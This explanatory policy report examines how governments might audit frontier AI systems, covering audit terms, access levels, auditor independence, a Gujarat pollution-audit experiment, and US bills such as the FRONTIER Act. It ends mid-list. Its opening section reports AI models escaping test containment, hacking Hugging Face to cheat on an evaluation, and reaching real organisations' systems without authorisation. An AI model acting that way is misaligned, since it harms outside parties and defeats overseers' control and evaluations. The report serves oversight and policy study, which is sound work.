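# Government audits of AI systems: how they can be designed and what legal authority they need

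## What it means for a government to audit an AI system

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of a model, a system or a developer (the firm that trains the model) against a stated standard. It ends in a judgement that other people can rely on. The standard may be a statute, a technical norm or the developer's own published safety rules. Governments have long run or overseen such checks on aircraft, nuclear plants and company accounts. The practice is new in AI, and the phrase "government audit" covers arrangements ranging from officials testing a model themselves to private firms working under a state licence.

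Several jurisdictions already have parts of such a regime. China's 2023 measures on generative AI provide for security assessments and inspections under government authority. For some high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are organisations that member states designate to assess products before sale (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). In the United States, the states acted first. Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo an independent audit every year. California created a registry of AI auditors, and Virginia ordered a study of how to license them (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). In Congress, six House members from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives,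 2026) on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### Why governments took this up

Developers know far more about their models than any state does. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessment relies on public documents and on products that anyone can use, which rarely show under what conditions a developer ran its tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. More disclosure would narrow the gap but not close it, because some details, such as how a model might help someone build a weapon, should stay confidential, and many others mean little to a reader without expert training. This is the argument for having an auditor examine the confidential material and publish only a conclusion.

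In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president, urged federal agencies to use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI. In its nonbinding *Recommendations* (2024), NTIA conceded that the field of AI auditing was too immature for a requirement covering every high-risk system, but predicted that a mandate would speed the field's growth. It also said that private audits do not make inspection by regulators less important.

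Events in 2026 made government audits of AI more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report followed five weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. Two independent research firms published reports on the same day as OpenAI's, but Forlini (2026) listed matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed.

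Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched roughly 141,000 of its own transcripts. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The search had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found the batch while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and had agreed to investigate. In September Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but on a longer look it judged that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. Nothing suggests bad faith, but a developer's first account of its own incident can be incomplete, and a government without its own access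 cannot tell whether it is.

### Five words for checking

The terms evaluation, audit, inspection, certification and licensing overlap in everyday use, and researchers do not agree on their definitions. A February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, helps distinguish them. OpenAI's published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, call for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the model met the framework's high-risk threshold and that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing it without those safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

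An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it might be a set of hacking exercises that produces a score. The score can place the model above or below a risk threshold, but it doesn't show what the developer did next.

In a compliance audit, the auditor would determine what the disputed clause requires, obtain records of the safeguards in force on the day of release, and conclude whether OpenAI followed its framework. An adequacy assessment is more ambitious because the assessor must judge whether the safeguards were good enough to keep the risk acceptable, whatever the framework required. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy assessment. The FRONTIER Act provides for a yearly compliance audit for large developers and, for the very largest, an assessment of whether their measures reach "acceptable levels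 of catastrophic risk mitigation".

Inspection means examining premises, records or systems firsthand, and in regulation it usually means officials doing so under legal powers. An inspector at OpenAI could read the deployment logs of GPT-5.3-Codex and question the engineers who approved its release. The inspection might supply evidence for a full audit or establish a single fact, such as whether staff had switched a safeguard on.

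Certification is a formal statement that something meets a set of requirements. A hospital or bank could rely on a certificate for GPT-5.3-Codex without reading the audit behind it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) sets out the standard vocabulary for the US standards agency NIST, in which testing, inspection and audit all supply evidence, and certification attests to the decision based on that evidence. Accreditation is a finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work.

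A licence is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. If the law had required one for models of this class, OpenAI could not have released GPT-5.3-Codex until the licensing authority was satisfied with the safeguards. A bad audit does not block a release unless another rule gives it that effect. In the US bills, licensing usually applies to auditors, and developers need no permission to release anything.

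### Method, evidence, judgement

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a study of nine high-risk industries, divides every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence, and judging it. Some audits, for example, use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The auditor first chooses or builds the benchmarks, which requires knowledge of both the model and the danger in question. The auditor then runs the model through them, which can take substantial engineering. Finally, the auditor reads the results, decides whether they call for more tests or for corrections by the developer, and writes the report.

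Different people can take the three steps, and a government can influence an audit without taking all of them. Control of the method matters because nobody can judge evidence that the method never called for. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour as serious as that in the 2026 incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. This problem is not limited to one firm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

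Stein and colleagues also divide audits by what they examine. A governance audit examines how the firm identifies risks, where it sets thresholds, who is responsible for a release and what happens in an emergency. A security audit examines the physical and digital defences that protect the firm's software and data from outsiders, including the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A model audit examines the model's capabilities, its behaviour under hostile prompting and its effects on the people who use it.

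The Hugging Face breach involved all of these. The models attacked a real company, the test environment failed to contain them, and OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. A team that had only scored the models on benchmarks would have missed most of that. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because risk arises from how software, hardware and management decisions interact.

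### How much the auditor can see

Black-box access lets an auditor put inputs into a model and read the outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access lies between the two. An auditor might, for example, see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word without seeing the weights.

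Black-box testing yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, works on any kind of model, and requires the developer to reveal little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats it as the minimum that any auditor should have. Still, white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it slightly to reveal abilities hidden by its refusals. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add a further category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Outside-the-box access would matter most in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because prompting the model could not establish which internal safeguards OpenAI had in place on a given day in February.

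Access also limits how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company chooses to supply, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could not currently meet a statutory requirement for certainty.

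### Three degrees of state involvement

In the most direct arrangement, government officials do the audit. They can hold security clearances and legal mandates that private firms lack, though public bodies tend to be slow to add staff. In a less direct arrangement, the state appoints an outside expert, who answers to the state and has a reason to work carefully in order to be appointed again.

In the loosest arrangements, the developer hires the auditor. The auditor then has some reason to be lenient, because the developer decides whether to hire it again. The state can counter this by requiring auditors to hold a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to carry out the adequacy assessments, and would have to revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence from the AI industry. The bill's rules for the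 yearly compliance audit are looser, since the developer could hire any competent third party, provided that neither has a financial interest in the other.

### What consent can achieve, and where a statute has to begin

Governments can do a fair amount without forcing developers to cooperate. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release with the developers' agreement. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. A government can also publish guidance, or refuse to buy from suppliers who won't let their systems be evaluated.

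But the developer shapes the terms of access, which are usually set in individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees. It can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is disclosed. Even a generous agreement has limits. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it, but only for eight weeks, with an extension only if both sides agree. An invitation is weaker than an agreement. After the Hugging Face breach, senators from both parties sent OpenAI demands for information, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). A Senate subcommittee then invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, but he declined, according to the chairman's account in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

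A government needs legal authority to compel an audit because a public agency has only the powers that the law gives it, and a private company has no general duty to show its weights or logs to whoever asks. If officials are to audit, the statute must let them demand evidence and must oblige developers to keep it, since developers may otherwise lawfully delete it before the audit. According to a Brookings Institution article quoted in a footnote in NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), many US agencies lacked authority to subpoena data, code and models or to make companies retain them. If the state appoints an expert, the statute must give the expert some of the state's powers and impose a duty of secrecy. Licensing auditors does not by itself compel developers to be audited, so the law must also require developers to hire a licensed auditor. Otherwise, only the careful firms will pay for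 audits.

Some developers now accept this. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal mandate of independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The harder disagreements concern what a mandate should contain, and any audit statute has to settle at least these questions:

- Who audits, who chooses the auditor, and who pays?
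- Which developers and systems does the law cover, and from what moment? The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, so a duty that begins at public release would have come too late.
- Against what standard does the auditor judge? Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot: a standard that covers the cord and ignores the heating element cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe.
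- What may the auditor see, copy and test, and whom may the auditor question?
- What follows from a bad finding, and who has the power to impose it?

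## Who carries out the audit: officials, appointed experts or licensed firms

Public bodies do more of the audit work in some dangerous industries than in others. In US aviation, they are heavily involved in writing the audit method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies mostly oversee the auditors. A government that wants AI audits has to decide which arrangement to copy, and it may want different ones for different parts of the audit.

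### What nine regulated industries do

Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They rated each industry low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3) on seven factors. Four make up what they call criticality: the harm an accident could do to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a firm's claims, and the sensitivity of the information the auditor has to see. The other three are market concentration, public attention and the rarity of the auditor's skills.

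Few of these have a ready-made measure, so the team used proxies, such as the UK government's National Risk Register for potential harm and counts of Google News results for public attention. Market concentration does have an established measure, the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For AI, the team assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. That gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, and the team counted anything above 1,000 as high.

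The table shows each industry's average score and the audit steps in which its regulator takes part.

| What the audit covers | Average score | Regulator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Method, evidence and judgement |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | Method, evidence and judgement |
| Medical software | 2.29 | Method, evidence and judgement |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | Method, evidence and judgement |
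| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two of the three steps |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Method only |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | Method only |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Method only |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Method only |

Regulators do more of the auditing themselves in the industries with higher scores. Stein and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Officials are more independent than hired firms, but regulators are slow to add staff. That matters less in a concentrated market, where there are few firms to audit. It would be a serious problem for radio devices, which are too numerous and varied for one agency to check.

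They use this pattern to derive a procedure for choosing an auditor. The government first asks how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the auditor should be an official or someone the state appoints. The developer should select the auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The government then asks how many audits there will be, and who has, or could quickly acquire, the skills, staff and access to do them efficiently. Finally, it chooses an auditor based on the answers.

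For AI, the procedure divides audits between public bodies and private firms. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in model tests that concern critical risks such as national security, need grey-box or white-box access, and expose sensitive information. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon meets all of these conditions. The team doing it might combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmark tests. The state would accredit these firms and punish poor work.

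They also expect the split between public and private auditors to change. In aviation, healthcare and several of the other cases, public bodies learned from years of access to firms' information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work. On this view, the state does its own testing partly to learn what a good test looks like.

The main weakness of the nine-case study, which it acknowledges, is that it did not measure whether any of the regimes works. It recorded what governments do and assumed that a good fit between auditor and industry makes audits effective. Aviation shows why that assumption is risky. It has the second-highest score in the table and a regulator involved at every step, yet Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a lesson in excessive self-certification and deference to the manufacturer. Some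 of the study's proxies are also loose. For medical software, the nearest entry in the risk register was an accident involving dangerous goods.

The larger problem is that the scoring doesn't settle where AI belongs on the scale. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from below power grids to above nuclear plants, because its risks are so uncertain. Their case for public testing, in which officials and appointed experts audit directly, therefore depends on AI's risks being comparable to those of aviation or nuclear power. The scoring can't show that they are, although the 2026 break-ins by models under test make the low end of the range harder to believe.

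### The case for private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the work to private firms, in a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", much like the auditing of company accounts. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the firms, and act against negligent or misleading audits.

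Their main argument is that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the specialised staff needed to audit frontier systems, which change fast and require auditors to have sustained access to confidential material. This is a serious objection to an all-government regime, which Stein and colleagues roughly estimate would need hundreds of auditors in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. The objection is weaker against a public body that does only the most sensitive tests. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI already do useful tests of this kind before release.

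Another concern is that government auditing could concentrate power. Governments will regulate AI developers, enforce the rules and make national security policy. If they also do the auditing, a single institution will control most of the oversight. For example, an agency could use an audit as leverage in a dispute with a developer. Private auditors have different incentives and would fail in different ways.

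Several of the people who signed this proposal work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions. They have a stake in who carries out audits, but they acknowledge the main weakness of private auditing. They discuss the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, and warn about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

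That warning applies with special force to AI. The concentrated market that makes public auditing manageable for Stein and colleagues makes private auditing hazardous, because an audit firm with five or six possible clients can hardly afford to lose one. Brundage and colleagues propose several protections:

- Auditors and developers would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor.
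- People moving between developers and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw a firm's accreditation. The model is the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal.

They also call for urgent work on making auditors' pay less dependent on the audited company. The list does not establish how far disclosure and supervision can fix the problem if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

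### What happened when Gujarat changed who hired the auditor

In a field experiment in India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, to change how factories got their environmental auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the existing system, which the state's High Court had introduced in 1996, a factory with high pollution potential hired and paid a private firm to measure its emissions. The auditor visited three times a year and sent its report to the factory and the regulator. The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator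 could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit would cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At those prices, at least some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

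The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
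- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to arouse suspicion than very low readings. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for large violations.

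Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, the firms still told the truth more often for clients that had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the result.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, backchecks would do little, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. They do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

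They also caution that the result may not hold in other sectors or countries, and AI differs in two ways that matter. Auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same technology, so a large gap between their readings suggested misreporting, whereas two competent teams testing an AI model may disagree in good faith. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms to assign, while only a small group of organisations could audit frontier AI. These differences bear more on whether Gujarat's reforms would work for AI than on whether AI audits face the same problem. In either industry, an auditor who depends on a client for repeat business has a reason to please it, and a vaguer standard makes it easier to shade the result without lying outright.

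### How US laws and bills divide the work

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would give government the most direct role. It would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part, and could not deploy a covered system unless they complied. The department oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has staff with security clearances and long experience handling weapons secrets. The programme is close to what Stein and colleagues recommend for the most sensitive tests, and it avoids the Gujarat problem because the developer doesn't choose the tester. But a testing programme mainly covers what systems can do, so someone else would still have to check whether the developer follows its own safety rules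 from day to day.

Illinois took a lighter approach, requiring a yearly independent audit. California and New York have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires third-party audits, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, follows the same model for its yearly compliance audit. The auditor would need experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The bill would ban financial ties between the auditor and the developer, and would stop the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor would have to list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, and the lead auditor would have to sign it. The report would go to the developer, which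 would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the government.

For the very largest developers, the bill adds licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). An earlier version of this idea appeared in June 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As DLA Piper describes it, the director of CAISI would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one for audits and assessments twice a year, or more often if the director asked. The same organisation would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. These provisions would expire after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, and by December it had still not been formally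 introduced in Congress, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July. It moves the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and spells out how an organisation gets a licence and loses it. An applicant would submit a plan that covers at least these matters:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it will use to judge a developer's safety measures;
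- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them;
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models change;
- its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the assessing.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant had shown it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Regulations would also require independent verification organisations (IVOs) to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest.

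An IVO's licence would have to be revoked if its plan was materially misleading, it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, it lost its independence, technological change made its methods obsolete, or it failed in its statutory duties. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had reported the failure, had recommended adequate corrections, and could show that the developer had not made them. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report failures in writing.

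The IVO would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer draft before the government saw it. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then consider an emergency order. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on the IVO market and on threats to its independence.

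Other parts of the bill weaken these incentives. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The fines in this part of the bill fall on developers, and none is attached to a false report by an IVO. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter the market, since one large judgement could bankrupt a small audit firm. It does leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless audit. (Whether Congress may give private firms such a role at all is a separate constitutional question.)

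California may take the choice of auditor away from developers under a bill called AB 1. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Newsweek reports that the state would assign evaluators to oversee large frontier developers. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) describes them as third parties inside the companies, which makes them closer to appointed experts than to state-employed inspectors. The details may change. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the bill in *RTFB* (2026) but expected its drafters to fix technical problems first.

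### Which safeguards answer the Gujarat finding

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would "retain" its IVO, just as it would its compliance auditor. The bill expressly lets developers pay compliance auditors. Its section on IVOs provides no other source of payment, so developers would presumably pay IVOs too. This arrangement looks more like the system that failed in the Gujarat trial than the one that replaced it.

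| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, trial rules | IVOs in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer, among licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | Presumably the developer |
| Who repeats the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings | An IVO, if the Under Secretary requires it |
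| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | Loss of certification | Loss of certification | Loss of licence |

The comparison is a little unfair to the bill, because its licensing test is much more demanding than Gujarat's certification and it allows revocation based on results, which has no close equivalent in Gujarat. Gujarat's regulator also thought so little of the audit reports that it barely reviewed them, whereas the Under Secretary would have IVO reports to act on at least every six months. Still, the threat of losing a licence deters bad audits only if someone is likely to discover them, and Gujarat's auditors went on inventing readings for years under that threat.

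The ban on tying fees to results has a similar gap. It stops a developer from cutting an auditor's pay after an unwelcome report, but the developer could still hire a different firm the next year, and auditors would know it. Rotation doesn't fix this, since an auditor who has to leave one client soon needs another. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and its auditors still had an incentive to build a reputation for leniency.

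Assignment by the state deals with the problem more directly, which is the main attraction of the California bill. Adding it to the FRONTIER Act would take only a small amendment, because the Under Secretary will already have a list of licensed IVOs. Pooled payment would not be much harder to add. The Act already lets the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend those fees to cover assessments. Stein and colleagues likewise suggest funding public bodies and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees. Neither change requires the government to employ model testers, so people who accept Brundage and colleagues' doubts about government capacity could support both.

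The bill as drafted allows a limited form of backcheck. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but is not required to, and the same IVO could carry it out. An agency that is short of time or wants to avoid conflict might never order one. Requiring a second team to recheck a random share of each IVO's work would be closer to what the researchers did in Gujarat.

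The second team could usefully rerun a capability test under the same conditions, or recheck the logs to see whether a safeguard was on when the first auditor said it was. These are matters of fact, and a bonus for accuracy could work for them. But an adequacy assessment ends in a judgement about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no known correct answer to check that judgement against. Paying IVOs to agree with a second opinion might only teach them to guess what the other firm will say. For these judgements, independence has to come mostly from who appoints and pays the auditor, and from the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose, because the promise of a well-paid job at the developer can work as a bribe.

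Duflo and colleagues note that a two-year experiment gave auditors less reason to protect their place in the scheme than a permanent one would have. The Great American AI Act draft has the same defect because it would expire after three years. As the end date approaches, a licence loses value and an IVO risks less by going easy on a client.

Random assignment and backchecking both require several auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO takes effect within a year of the first licence being granted to an organisation that can take on a client. If only one or two organisations qualify, random assignment achieves little, and the only available backchecker may be a direct competitor, or there may be none. The government would then have to do the rechecking itself, which requires officials who can test a frontier model.

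## Which developers and systems are covered, and when an audit is triggered

Few people can audit a frontier model, so a law has to pick out the developers and systems that most need auditing. Legislators have defined coverage in four ways: by the computing power used to train a model, by the developer's revenue and spending, by the system's purpose, and by letting a regulator name particular models. Many laws combine two or more of these. A law also has to specify when an audit is due.

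### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so belongs in its strictest category for such models, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the US, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all set a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

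A common estimate needs only the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter, for a total of about six. One of the European Commission's reference models had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 7.5 × 10²² operations, the same figure that PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports.

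A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens lands just above the EU line and far below the American one:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens crosses both:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 1.05 × 10²⁶

The formula covers only the main training run, but the US definitions also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. So a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the main run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

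Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend it as a single, reasonably simple number that reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, while calling it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Compute alone would also cover harmless, specialized models. For example, under the guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if it can do little else, even though it exceeds the Commission's guideline figure of 10²³. The US laws similarly cover only models with broad training data and general abilities.

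The more serious problem is that training methods improve while the compute threshold stays fixed. The larger model in the example is 5% above the American threshold. If its developer could match its capability with 5% less compute, the resulting model would fall outside all four US definitions. Developers can also increase capability by training a small model on a large model's outputs, or by letting a model reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. The California legislature anticipated some of this. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require a new law.

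A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier by then. The threshold will therefore need to rise so that auditors don't spend time on routine models, or fall to cover efficient ones, and possibly both at different times.

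The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds but never lower them, even though the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower thresholds. This restriction gives small developers some certainty and stops the agency from expanding its own jurisdiction. It also means that Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds, such as one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

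California has a similar problem. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, beginning by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend a lower threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it.

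### Revenue and spending

The three state laws require every developer of a frontier model to meet some duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new model. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Financial thresholds like this are meant to spare firms that could not afford the paperwork or an auditor. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns.

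| Law or bill | Compute | Money | Regular outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in a year | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in a year | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Yearly, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yearly |
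| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yearly, plus assessments at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, treats a frontier model developer as "very large" only if it meets thresholds for both revenue and AI spending. A developer that had $3 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI over the past 36 months would meet the spending threshold but not the revenue threshold. It would therefore count as "large" and need the yearly compliance audit, but not an adequacy assessment by an IVO.

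The revenue condition does more harm at the threshold for the lower tier. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion on AI but sold only $40 million worth of products would be in neither tier, so it would need no audit. A company that kept its strongest models for its own use could be in this position. Requiring either the revenue or the spending, instead of both, would close the gap, and the compute threshold would still exclude firms with modest AI projects.

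The federal and state tests also give different results for some companies. A firm with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would displace closely related state laws, including the Illinois one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, so this firm could end up with no required audit.

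Two details of the accounting affect who falls inside the line:

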